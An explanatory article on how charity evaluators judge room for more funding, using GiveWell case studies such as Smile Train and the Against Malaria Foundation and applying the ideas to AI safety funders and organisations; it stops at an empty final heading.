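# Room for more funding at AI safety organisations, and how a limited supply of people affects what donations achieve

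## What does it mean for a charity to have room for more funding?

A charity's room for more funding is the amount of extra money it could use at or above a donor's minimum standard of value. The term is used in charity evaluation, which compares organisations for donors who want their gifts to do as much good as possible. Early uses concerned health charities in poor countries. Donors now also apply the term to organisations that work on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.

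A charity with an excellent record may do little with the next dollar, because the record shows what earlier money achieved with the staff, partners and opportunities the charity had at the time. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, therefore argues that an outstanding programme is not enough to justify a gift. The programme may also depend on skilled labour, political support or a suitable population to serve, and a donation does not necessarily bring more of these. For example, GiveWell judged that Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft surgery, was limited by a shortage of surgeons rather than money. Asking a charity whether it needs more money seldom settles the matter, since charity representatives almost never tell GiveWell that they have enough.

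### Average and marginal value

The average value of a charity's spending is all the good it has done divided by all the money it has spent. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, and this is what a new donor buys. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) pictures the relation as a curve, with money received along the bottom and good achieved up the side. Marginal value is the slope of the curve at the point the charity has reached. (The Centre is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to help others most.)

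The curve usually flattens as the money grows, because an organisation that chooses sensibly takes its best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, once guessed that, at the scale he had in mind, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. The Centre's paper extends his guess to every scale, which Karnofsky did not, and arrives at a curve on which good done grows as money to the power of about 0.3. The slope of x^0.3 is 0.3 × (x^0.3 ÷ x), and the part in brackets is the average good done per dollar. So on that curve the next dollar always does about 30 per cent as much good as the average dollar before it, however strong the organisation's record.

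### A worked example

Suppose a charity has spent $2 million and produced 200 units of good. A unit can be whatever the donor cares about, such as a year of healthy life. The charity has plans for another $1 million, but some are better than others.

| Money | Good produced | Rate per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million already spent | 200 units | 100 units |
| Next $500,000 | 40 units | 80 units |
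| $500,000 after that | 10 units | 20 units |

A donor also needs a funding bar, which is the lowest value per dollar at which that donor will still make a grant. Suppose the bar is 50 units per $1 million. The charity's next $500,000 would produce value at a rate of 80 units per $1 million, and the $500,000 after that at a rate of 20. Only the first $500,000 meets the bar, so the charity's room for more funding is $500,000.

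Donors can't see this from the charity's average. If they supplied the whole $1 million, the charity would have produced 250 units with $3 million, or about 83 per million, which is still well above the 50 the donor requires. Judging the $1 million as a single grant is also misleading. It would produce 50 units, exactly what the donor requires, but the second $500,000 would produce only 10 of them, less than half of the 25 it could produce elsewhere. If the donor can really get 50 units per million elsewhere, splitting the $1 million equally between this charity and the alternative would produce 40 + 25 = 65 units.

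A funding gap is the difference between what an organisation could use well and what it expects to receive. If a charity could use $500,000 well and its regular donors are likely to give $300,000 anyway, the gap left for new donors is $200,000. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) calculates the gap by subtracting the money GiveWell projects each charity will have from the total the charity says it could use productively over three years.

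The counterfactual is what would have happened without the donation. The donor in the example can take credit for 40 units only if the charity would not otherwise have received the $500,000 and the money would have achieved nothing elsewhere. If another funder would have given the money instead, the figure changes. Fungibility is the ability of a charity or another donor to move other money in response to a gift, so that the gift's effect differs from its stated purpose. A donor might restrict $100,000 to a charity's surgical programme. If the charity then shifts $100,000 of its unrestricted money from surgery to advertising, the number of operations does not change and the donor has in effect paid for advertisements. GiveWell advises against relying on such restrictions for this reason.

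### Why the answer depends on the donor

In this example, the amount of room depends on the donor's bar. A donor who insists on 90 units per million finds no room, while one who accepts 20 finds room for the full $1 million. The charity, its staff and its plans are the same in both cases, so saying that a charity "has room" is incomplete without specifying the bar.

In 2019 GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households, could productively use over $450 million more than it expected to receive over three years. GiveWell still ranked this gap below much smaller ones, because it thought the best of those would do about 17 times as much good per dollar. GiveWell (2021) later defined its total room for more funding as the sum of the opportunities it had found that met its bar, which was then usually eight times the value of cash transfers. Under that definition,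 a gap like GiveDirectly's can add nothing to the total even if the charity could use the money productively.

GiveWell says it may lower its cost-effectiveness bar when it expects to have more money to give away, and may raise it when it expects to have less. Earlier in 2026 it lowered the bar from eight times its benchmark to six, which it estimated might allow around $90 million of grants that year that it might not otherwise have made.

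The Centre for Effective Altruism's paper justifies using a bar on the grounds that a donor always has another use for the money, and should fund a charity only until the best alternative becomes better value. A charity's gap can therefore shrink because a different charity has improved. The paper contrasts this with a strict notion of a gap, on which money past a certain total achieves nothing, and calls it doubtful that anyone believes in such a gap. In an intermediate case, returns drop steeply at one point but not to zero, so donors with quite different bars agree on the size of the gap. This is true of the charity in the example, where any bar above 20 and up to 80 gives a gap of $500,000.

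Such sharp steps are probably uncommon. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues that expected returns mostly decline smoothly. An organisation's opportunities tend to differ gradually in quality, and even where a hard limit exists, nobody knows exactly where it is. Money that a charity cannot spend on its main programme this year is also rarely worthless, because the charity can save it for next year, spend less of its senior staff's time on fundraising, or hire people who will let it do more later. A published gap of $5 million is therefore best read as the point beyond which further donations would do too little good to meet someone's funding threshold. Returns can also rise over some ranges. Half a salary is not enough to hire anyone, so the second half may be worth far more than the first.

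### What stops money from turning into work

Extra donations usually start to achieve less because a charity is short of something that money alone does not supply, most obviously people. Smile Train depends on surgeons, for example, and a research group that needs a handful of specialists may reach the same limit much sooner, with higher pay attracting only a few more. Managers are also in short supply. Somebody has to choose projects for new staff, read their drafts and run the payroll, and a director who hires ten people in a year may have little time left for the work that made the organisation good.

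Partners and local conditions can also limit how much money a charity can use. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, believed in 2019 that it could use tens of millions of dollars in countries where it had not worked before, but had not yet identified the countries. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, GiveWell could not tell whether extra donations would help the relief effort. People there needed a great deal, but several of the worst obstacles were logistical and had little to do with money, and the large number of non-profits may have been making things worse. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that extra donations would not help the relief effort, because the Japanese government could afford the best possible response and was asking non-profits for only limited help.

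Sometimes a charity can't use more money because the institution that hosts it won't allow it to. The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford University, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, that studied existential risks before most academics took them seriously. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, describes how one of its researchers, Jan Kulveit, led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Staff measured bureaucracy in "Oxfords", with one Oxford equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's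 account. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Management also played some part, and a senior colleague who resigned in 2021 wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university. The institute had willing donors throughout, but it eventually had almost no way to use their money.

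A charity can also run out of good ideas. Animal Charity Evaluators observes that an organisation can typically absorb some growth but might have no plan for money beyond a certain amount. A whole field may also be short of organisations. EA Funds, a group of pooled donation funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued in August 2026 that work on advanced AI had plenty of infrastructure for finding and training people but much less for starting organisations to employ them, and that organisations need founders as much as they need money. It wanted to increase the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money the field can spend well in a given period.

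Discussing a field's funding gap as a whole also hides differences within the field. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* points out that GiveWell typically looks for organisations that can absorb about $10 million a year or more, because it can examine only a limited number in depth. So a small and very effective poverty charity may go unfunded while donors assume that all the good charities in the area are already funded.

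Existential-risk organisations are harder to judge on all of these points. A charity that distributes bed nets can count them and estimate deaths averted, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (2025), a major grantmaker in this field, finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less useful for such goals and relies on intermediate aims and qualitative comparison. Many of these organisations are also small and need rare combinations of skills, so one hire or resignation can change how much money they could use.

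### The organisations that recur

Much of the vocabulary for discussing room for more funding comes from GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes and does not evaluate AI safety groups. GiveWell (2026) reported $418 million in grants for 2025 and expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, say in *Our Story* that they founded the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away most of their wealth.

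Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so older sources call it Open Philanthropy. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, and it had been funding AI safety work since 2015.

Two smaller funders have specialised in risks to humanity's long-term future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and Skype co-founder, and expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, many of them to individuals and new projects. Its managers stepped down in 2026. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending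 Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers had entered the field, that the managers had other valuable work to do, and that some of the most exciting grants created legal trouble for the fund's host. EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, under a new team in August 2026.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organisations that spend such money. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. After selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, it took its present name in January 2013 to avoid confusion, according to MIRI (2013). Earlier arguments about the "Singularity Institute" are therefore about MIRI.

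MATS, originally short for Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars, is a non-profit that runs a 12-week fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, in which newcomers do research under mentors from AI companies and independent groups. This is field-building, work that brings people into a field and trains or places them. MATS describes reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, and it exists to increase the number of people other organisations could hire.

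## How do charity evaluators test whether more money would help?

*Some simple ways to check “room for more funding”* describes GiveWell's earliest test, which used a charity's accounts. GiveWell asked whether the charity was large enough to absorb much more money, and whether its spending had been growing, since a growing charity could probably keep growing. It also compared the charity's reserves with its size. Low reserves suggested that the charity might not survive a bad year, while very high reserves suggested that it was accumulating money it could not spend well. GiveWell also looked at which programmes had grown and which the charity planned to expand. It had no set formula, and one bad answer did not rule a charity out.

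A charity's accounts can raise doubts about whether it needs more money without settling them. The Nurse-Family Partnership is an American charity that helps local agencies send nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers. From 2007 to 2009 it took in about twice as much as it spent, and by 2009 its assets were about two and a half times its yearly expenses. GiveWell (2010) worried that it was receiving more than it could productively use. But the charity had recently secured commitments of about $50 million for a plan meant to last ten years. Early in such a plan, a healthy charity's accounts look much the same as those of a charity that has run out of things to do.

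In its first year, GiveWell asked grant applicants what a significant increase in funding would let them do that they could not do otherwise. It found most of the answers unhelpful, because charities tried to tell the funder what it wanted to hear and were often very bad at guessing what that was.

### Smile Train and earmarked gifts

Charts on Smile Train's website implied that it provided cleft operations for $250 each and that donations mainly paid for them. GiveWell's *Smile Train* (2009) compared this with the charity's own figures. Smile Train reported 90,000 to 95,000 operations in 2008, and its latest tax return showed expenses of around $85 million, or roughly $900 per operation. Less than half of the spending went directly on operations. Another $23.6 million went on information materials about clefts. Some of the rest went to other charities, including a few that flew American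 surgeons abroad, which the charts presented as too expensive.

When a member of GiveWell's staff had asked about this in 2006, the explanation was a "doctor shortage". Smile Train was paying for as many $250 operations as it could and had money left over. It removed the charts soon after GiveWell criticised them. GiveWell then pointed to a newspaper report that Smile Train had been trying to give unrestricted money to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of inventing tens of thousands of operations. Smile Train probably would not have offered money to a rival it distrusted if it could have spent that money on more operations of its own. Its president also conceded that some countries, such as Somalia and Haiti, had too few surgeons to meet the need.

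Some of Smile Train's donors replied that $250 was only its average contribution to a partner hospital, and that surgery also requires training and equipment. This is a fair answer to the complaint about cost, but it does not show that another $250 would pay for another operation. Of the items they listed, only training could ease the shortage, and a gift that trains a surgeon may produce no operations this year but many in later years.

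Restricting a gift to surgery would not overcome the shortage, because Smile Train could move the same amount of unrestricted money out of surgery. GiveWell's *Room for more funding and fungibility* (2010) quotes a fundraiser who dismissed other charities' worries about restricted gifts as "an accounting issue".

The philosopher Toby Ord commented that GiveWell's main post about earmarking went too far. He argued that some charities with two programmes will surely spend more on the one donors favour, even when they could cancel out the donors' preference. He was probably right about some charities, but earmarking only changes how a charity divides its money and cannot supply a surgeon the charity lacks. Large foundations have a better option because, as GiveWell points out, they can give enough at once to make the money conditional on a specific project.

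### Scenario analysis

From late 2009 GiveWell asked charities what they would do at several levels of funding, a method it called scenario analysis. VillageReach, which was trying to improve vaccine delivery in Mozambique, was the first to give a good answer. According to GiveWell's *VillageReach's answer to the “room for more funding” question*, the charity had enough money to expand into either Cabo Delgado province or part of neighbouring Niassa. Another $400,000 would let it work in both over the next year. If it raised more than $1.5 million, GiveWell would expect it to start planning for further provinces, at about $1 million a year. If it raised more than $2.5 million within the year, GiveWell would probably stop recommending it.

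Anyone could check these answers later. If VillageReach raised $2 million and had no plans to expand to new provinces, donors would know to ask why. Donors can't check the effect of a restricted gift this way, because nobody can observe what the charity would have done without it. When first asked, VillageReach gave only the minimum amount it needed to keep going. Funders usually ask for that figure and rarely ask for the maximum a charity could use.

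VillageReach soon passed its $1.5 million target, and GiveWell began to worry that it would influence more money than it knew how to place well. In November 2011 GiveWell removed the charity from first place because it no longer saw a short-term need. A few months later VillageReach needed money again. It now expected roughly twice its original costs and had cut its plans from eight provinces to four, and GiveWell estimated its room for more funding at about $1.5 million for 2012. The room had grown largely because the work had become more expensive, which meant each dollar would buy less.

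GiveWell considered the Nurse-Family Partnership the strongest charity it knew of working on equality of opportunity in the United States, but GiveWell's *Nurse-Family Partnership and room for more funding* (2010) concluded that new gifts would in effect be "held for a rainy day". The charity wanted to live on fees from local programmes, but did not expect them to cover 98 per cent of its costs until 2021. GiveWell estimated that existing commitments would keep it going through 2015, and thought it unlikely to use new gifts to offer local agencies a cheaper service.

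One reader pointed out that if every donor stopped giving after hearing that a charity had no room for more funding, the charity would have to close. GiveWell replied that it starts with the money a charity expects from other sources and assumes that donors who follow GiveWell's advice will give nothing. When it finds no room, its advice is meant for those donors, and people who support the charity for their own reasons may be right to continue.

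By 2012 room for more funding had become "in some ways" GiveWell's primary criterion. GiveWell's *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* gives two main reasons. Staff needed to know what new money would pay for before they could decide which activities to evaluate, and many of the programmes with the best evidence already had enough money from other funders. Good Ventures' *Searching for Funding Gaps in Immunization and Micronutrient Delivery* describes how the two organisations searched at length for ways to pay for more vaccines, iodised salt and vitamin A but found none. Governments and international agencies already funded these programmes heavily, and logistics often seemed to be the main obstacle to reaching everyone.

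### Disaster appeals

Evaluators have little time for scenario analysis in an emergency. When GiveWell examined the 2010 earthquake appeals in *Does Haiti earthquake relief have room for more funding?*, donors had already given more than $560 million. The airport was congested, the seaport was unusable and many roads were blocked, so more supplies could have made the congestion worse. Doctors Without Borders, which had spent over $15 million in Haiti in 2008, had stopped seeking money for Haiti and was asking donors to support its general emergency fund instead.

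For GiveWell's *Haiti “room for more funding” at the organization level*, staff searched the websites of 17 charities raising money for Haiti to find out how much each hoped to raise, what it would spend the money on, how much it had raised so far and what it would do with any surplus. Only six gave a target, three appeared to report their progress and two explained what would happen to extra money. A year after the earthquake, GiveWell's *How much money has been given and spent for Haiti earthquake relief?* estimated that donors had given or pledged about $5.2 billion, of which relief organisations had spent about $1.6 billion. The unspent money suggests that a shortage of donations was not the main thing holding back relief in the first year. It does not prove that donors gave too much, since rebuilding takes years and the damage may have exceeded everything they gave.

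GiveWell's *Update on how to help Japan* describes a more definite procedure that GiveWell used after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Staff first check whether the authorities have asked for more aid than donors have promised. If so, they look for signs that money is the main obstacle, and then compare relief spending per person with spending per person on ordinary aid to the world's poor. Japan did not pass the first test. Its government had received offers from 91 countries and accepted help from about 15. The Japanese Red Cross had announced that it did not need outside assistance, although one of its directors later told a journalist, "we need lots of money".

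GiveWell (2011) explained that the Japanese government would pay for whatever relief and recovery required, so a foreign gift would free public money for something else or allow lower taxes. GiveWell did not mean that relief was cheap or unnecessary. Some readers objected that Japanese institutions are reluctant to ask for help and had refused help they needed after the Kobe earthquake. Such reluctance exposes a weakness in a test that starts from what people have requested.

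GiveWell's *Revisiting the 2011 Japan disaster relief effort* (2012) looked at how charities had used the donations. The Japanese Red Cross reported about $4.2 billion in cash grants to survivors and a recovery budget of about $676 million, of which 49 per cent went on sets of household appliances. It listed only about $5.6 million under its emergency headings. Several other charities had paid for festivals, sports or summer camps alongside basic supplies. GiveWell took this as support for its prediction that donations would mostly compensate survivors and pay for ordinary aid. The evidence fits, though GiveWell acknowledged that the Red Cross might have had a separate emergency budget, and cash grants may have helped survivors a great deal.

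### The Against Malaria Foundation

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) was slow to spend new donations, even though mosquito nets had seemed to be a rare example of a proven programme that still needed money. GiveWell named AMF its top charity in late 2011 and tracked $10.6 million in donations that resulted from the recommendation over the next two years. In that time, AMF completed one net distribution, in Malawi, which cost about $1 million, and was still looking for places to use the rest.

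The recommendation had caused part of the problem by bringing AMF enough money for about four million nets, when it had previously supplied non-profits with up to several hundred thousand at a time. To use that many, it had to negotiate with governments, which could often turn to much larger funders able to supply most of a country. In *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*, GiveWell judged this and AMF's demands for data to be the most important obstacles. Partners had to survey households beforehand and check every six months for three or four years whether people were using the nets, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012). AMF also preferred to pay only for nets, leaving others to fund shipping and monitoring. Its two full-time staff negotiated mostly by email and telephone, and GiveWell thought their direct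 manner had put some partners off.

AMF said it was reluctant to pay other costs partly because it had publicly promised that donations would buy nets. Ord had argued that some charities respect their donors' restrictions, and AMF was apparently one of them. AMF assumed that GiveWell's donors wanted this restriction, but GiveWell did not want it and thought it might be holding up agreements. AMF blamed the delays mainly on its insistence on preventing theft. It said it could distribute every net it could afford if it were willing to let thieves take many of them.

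A planned distribution in Sierra Leone fell through in September 2013, and on 26 November GiveWell suspended its recommendation of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). GiveWell thought that a few million dollars more would force AMF to find additional deals without making it a more attractive partner. A gift of $30 million to $40 million might have made it more attractive, because AMF could then have supplied a whole country. The value of extra money may therefore have fallen at first and risen again for a much larger gift.

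Giving What We Can kept recommending the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) after GiveWell suspended its own recommendation. *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) reported that AMF was highly confident of allocating all its money within six months, and wanted another $5 million for distributions that needed a decision by the end of March. AMF also saw no reason why a short delay would make nets much less useful. GiveWell told Giving What We Can that AMF would more likely than not spend its money within six months, and that giving to it was defensible, although waiting was better. The two evaluators disagreed more about the purpose of a recommendation than about AMF, since GiveWell suspended its recommendation partly because of the incentive that a public recommendation creates for charities.

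The following March, Jeff Kaufman's *How To Move More Nets?* (2014) described a side effect of the suspension. AMF held about $14.5 million but expected to be about $5 million short if all its current negotiations succeeded, so it had stopped adding distributions to its queue. GiveWell was waiting for AMF to commit its money, while AMF was waiting to see whether it would have enough. Kaufman suggested that donors promise the extra money in advance, on condition that AMF found places to use it. Donors could then keep their money until AMF needed it, and AMF could negotiate without the risk of promising nets it could not buy. He left open whether anyone could guarantee such a sum.

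In 2014 the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) agreed to supply 676,000 nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo for about $2 million. This was AMF's largest agreement to that point, but GiveWell still withheld its recommendation because most of AMF's money remained uncommitted (*Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets*). AMF then committed most of that money during the year to distributions in Congo and Malawi, and GiveWell made it a top charity again (*Our updated top charities for giving season 2015*, 2015).

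GiveWell turned out to be right in November 2013 that a lack of money was not what limited AMF. AMF reached no new agreements in 2015 either, and late that year it still held $18.5 million, so an extra gift at the time of the suspension might have sat unused for two years or more. But GiveWell estimated in 2015 that nets did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, so even a delayed gift to AMF would probably have done more good than the same gift to GiveDirectly. In 2013 GiveWell told a reader that a sizeable part of the money AMF was holding probably did more good there than it would have done at GiveDirectly, though GiveWell did not have a settled view.

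Donors could also have kept their money until AMF signed more agreements, perhaps with a promise like the one Kaufman proposed. The suspension was therefore a sound warning, but less convincing as advice to give elsewhere. The obstacle was temporary. The Longterm Wiki's copy of a GiveWell newsletter, covering the year to January 2025, lists a record grant of $96.3 million to AMF, about nine times the sum it had once struggled to find uses for.

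### Ranking gaps instead of charities

In 2015 GiveWell began ranking charities' individual funding gaps as well as the charities themselves, because a charity's first million dollars may do something very different from its twentieth. It gave high priority to "capacity-relevant" money, which affects what an organisation can do later, for example by paying for fundraising staff or preventing a damaging contraction. AMF's first $6.5 million fell into this category because it would let the charity work in a fifth country with a fifth partner. GiveWell also wanted each top charity to receive at least $1 million, to give other charities a reason to meet its standards.

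The remaining money, which GiveWell called "execution" funding, would pay for more of a charity's existing programme. GiveWell divided it into three levels:

- **Level 1** is the amount the charity will probably need in the coming year. With less than this, it is more likely than not that a shortage of money will hold back its work.
- **Level 2** is enough to give it about an 80 per cent chance of avoiding such a shortage.
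- **Level 3** raises that chance to about 95 per cent.

For AMF, GiveWell started with $70.4 million of distributions under negotiation and subtracted the $20.1 million it expected AMF to have, which left $50.3 million. GiveWell classed the first $6.5 million of this as capacity-relevant and the other $43.8 million as the Level 1 gap.

GiveWell ranked the gaps by judgement, but combining two of its estimates gives roughly the same order. A charity that has reached Level 2 still has a 20 per cent chance of running short, and one that has reached Level 3 has a 5 per cent chance. The money between those levels therefore has between a 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being needed. The table multiplies this chance by the value of a dollar spent on each charity's programme, counting a dollar of cash transfers as 1. AMF's programme counts as about 10, and that of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative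 (SCI), which treats parasitic worms, as about 5.

| Gap | Amount | Chance that the charity needs it | Chance × value | GiveWell's priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF, Level 1 | $43.8 million | over 50% | 5 to 10 | 2 |
| AMF, Level 2 | $24.0 million | 20–50% | 2 to 5 | 3 |
| SCI, Level 1 | $4.9 million | over 50% | 2.5 to 5 | 3 |
| AMF, Level 3 | $24.0 million | 5–20% | 0.5 to 2 | 4 |
| SCI, Level 2 | $11.6 million | 20–50% | 1 to 2.5 | 4 |
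| GiveDirectly, Level 1 | $24.8 million | over 50% | 0.5 to 1 | 5 |
| SCI, Level 3 | $8.8 million | 5–20% | 0.25 to 1 | 5 |
| GiveDirectly, Level 2 | $20.9 million | 20–50% | 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 |
| GiveDirectly, Level 3 | $28.6 million | 5–20% | 0.05 to 0.2 | 7 |

Nets seemed so much more cost-effective than cash that extra money for AMF still ranked above money for GiveDirectly, even though AMF probably wouldn't need it that year and GiveDirectly probably would. The calculation undervalues the higher levels, since it counts unneeded money as worthless when a charity could save it for the following year. It also depends on guesses about negotiations. GiveWell called its large recommendation for AMF "a good bet, but a risky one", and warned that it might not know for two or three years whether the new distributions had succeeded.

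### After the cuts to foreign aid

GiveWell still asks how extra money would change a charity's work. Its *Process for Identifying Top Charities*, updated in July 2025, also requires a top charity's programme to have funding gaps that meet GiveWell's current cost-effectiveness bar. GiveWell lowered that bar in 2026, so some less cost-effective gaps became eligible.

The amount of money available can change quickly. At the end of 2021, GiveWell had found about $450 million of giving opportunities and expected to raise more than that. A year later it faced a large funding shortfall, partly because falling share and cryptocurrency prices had reduced what donors were likely to give (GiveWell, 2022).

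In early 2025 the United States made large cuts to foreign aid, and GiveWell could no longer be confident about what other funders would pay for. It approved around $18 million in urgent grants in the early months. It expected need to increase, but the funding gaps were not yet clear, and it explained in a podcast episode why it had not yet granted more. In GiveWell's *Forecasting the Future of Global Health Funding* (2025), recorded that June, staff discussed how large the cuts would be in 2026 and 2027, whether governments would protect the most cost-effective programmes, and how other donors would respond.

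The cuts also made some of the results harder to check. In February 2025 the US aid agency stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many researchers use to measure health in poor countries. GiveWell has meanwhile put more work into checking its own past grants. It recently reviewed its spending on mosquito nets using several independent sources of data, interviews and a new statistical analysis, and it expects the findings to influence which net programmes it funds next.

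## What if another donor would have filled the gap?

A gift that fills a real funding gap can still change very little if another donor would have filled it. In *Doing good together* (2018), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, imagines a gap of $100,000 at the Future of Humanity Institute. Other donors would probably fill it in time, so a donor who considers only the good the institute does will overestimate what the gift achieves. But the gift still frees those donors to fund something else and saves the institute the time it would have spent finding them.

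Let V be the good the charity would do with the money, p the probability that a larger donor would otherwise have supplied it, and W the good the larger donor does with the money it saves. Then:

expected value of the gift = (1 − p) × V + p × W

There is a probability p that a larger donor would have given the charity the money anyway. In that case, the gift in effect pays for whatever the larger donor does next with that money. Otherwise, the gift pays for the charity's work.

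The charity in the first worked example could produce 40 units of good with its next $500,000, and the donor could get 25 units by giving the money elsewhere. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a foundation would otherwise have given the charity the $500,000.

| What the foundation does with the money it saves | W | Expected value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0 = 8 |
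| Funds something that just meets the donor's bar | 25 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 25 = 28 |
| Funds something nearly as good as the charity | 38 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 38 = 38.4 |

If the foundation does nothing with its savings, the donor should give elsewhere. If the foundation's alternative is nearly as good as the charity, the gift keeps 96 per cent of its value, even though the foundation would very probably have paid. The formula is equivalent to V − p × (V − W), so displacing another donor greatly reduces the gift's value only if displacement is likely and that donor's next choice is much worse. If that next choice is better than the charity (W is greater than V), displacing the donor makes the gift more valuable.

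Donors have to judge W by their own values. Someone who cares mainly about malaria may see little good in a foundation's grants for criminal justice reform. The money a donor saves the foundation also does good only if the foundation eventually spends it. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* models a large funder that still holds part of its fortune when advanced AI transforms the world, so some of the money it saves because of small donors' gifts does no good. ("Funging", from fungibility, is GiveWell's word for displacing another funder's money.) One commenter objected that the model seemed to treat a very rapid transformation as certain.

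### Estimating the chance

At the end of 2017 GiveWell began to estimate these quantities for every charity it recommended. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) estimated only about a 40 per cent chance that the marginal net distribution would go unfunded without AMF, so p was about 60 per cent. But accounting for other funders lowered AMF's estimated cost-effectiveness by only about a fifth, partly because those funders would do some good with the money they saved.

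A gift can also lead others to spend money. In GiveWell's illustration, a charity buys $5,000 of pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its $5,000. The charity therefore gets credit for 750 lives, at a little under $7 each.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question*, from 2024, applies the method to a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell estimated a 20 per cent chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65 per cent chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative, would pay if it did not. It thought money freed at the Global Fund would do about 14 per cent as much good as the drugs. If that figure also holds for the President's Malaria Initiative, a gift keeps 83 per cent of its value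 in Sokoto (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14) and 44 per cent in Togo (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14).

A reader asked where the 20 and the 65 came from, and a staff member answered that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", though GiveWell had occasionally checked what happened to programmes it declined to fund. The guesses may also be out of date, because the Global Fund had secured $11.34 billion after its November 2025 summit, against a target of $18 billion, according to the Center for Global Development. A fund short of money is less likely to step in and probably has better uses for anything it saves, so a gift should now be worth more on both counts.

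### Why Good Ventures left gaps open

In 2015 GiveWell's donors knew that the larger donor was Good Ventures, a foundation that could have given the top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. It asked GiveWell to recommend an amount. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) proposed that the foundation's grants for the year stay within 5 per cent of its available capital, and that each do substantially more good than cash transfers. If Good Ventures had filled every gap that met this standard, GiveWell would have had no top charities left to recommend to individuals. GiveWell expected individuals to give these charities tens of millions of dollars that year, and thought this could grow greatly.

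One option was for Good Ventures to wait until individuals had given in December and then fill whatever gaps remained. This would fund the charities fully, but an individual's gift would only reduce the foundation's. GiveWell thought most people would not notice this, but it did not want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it. Good Ventures could instead match individual gifts dollar for dollar, which would encourage giving but let individuals determine how much the foundation gave and where. GiveWell preferred "splitting", in which the foundation commits in advance to a fair share of the gap and gives that amount whatever others do.

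GiveWell described the split as all of the "must-fund" gaps, which came to $24.9 million, and half of the other gaps worth funding. Under its actual rule, which was less generous, Good Ventures would give the larger of the must-fund total and half of all the gaps suitable for individual donors. Half of all the gaps was about $44.4 million, which left $19.5 million after the must-fund gaps, or roughly 30 per cent of the other $63.9 million. GiveWell admitted that 50 per cent was hard to justify as a long-term share. It chose the figure largely to avoid relying on a forecast of individual giving, because that would have given donors a reason to hold back.

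A year later Good Ventures changed its approach. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how much good the foundation's "last dollar" would do, meaning money saved now and spent as its fortune ran out. In 2015 he had compared that dollar with a cash transfer. His new "very tentative, unstable guess" was that it would do more good than a gift to the top charities. He imagined four ways this might happen, such as a need for billions of dollars to reduce risks from AI or pandemics, and gave each an independent 10 per cent chance of offering a use five times as good as such a gift. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, which makes the last dollar's expected value 1.7 times that of the top charities even if the money otherwise achieves nothing.

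On its own, this was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, close to the previous year's amount, because his view might change again and a sudden cut would disrupt other people's plans. He was also uncomfortable supporting only unconventional causes. Because the $50 million did not depend on the size of the gaps, a small donor's gift could no longer reduce the total Good Ventures gave to these charities that year, although it might affect how the foundation divided the money. GiveWell also expected some high-value opportunities to go unfilled. Karnofsky still favoured splitting for the hardest cases, but regretted spending so much of the year on coordination when the value of the last dollar mattered more.

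### Hoffman's objections

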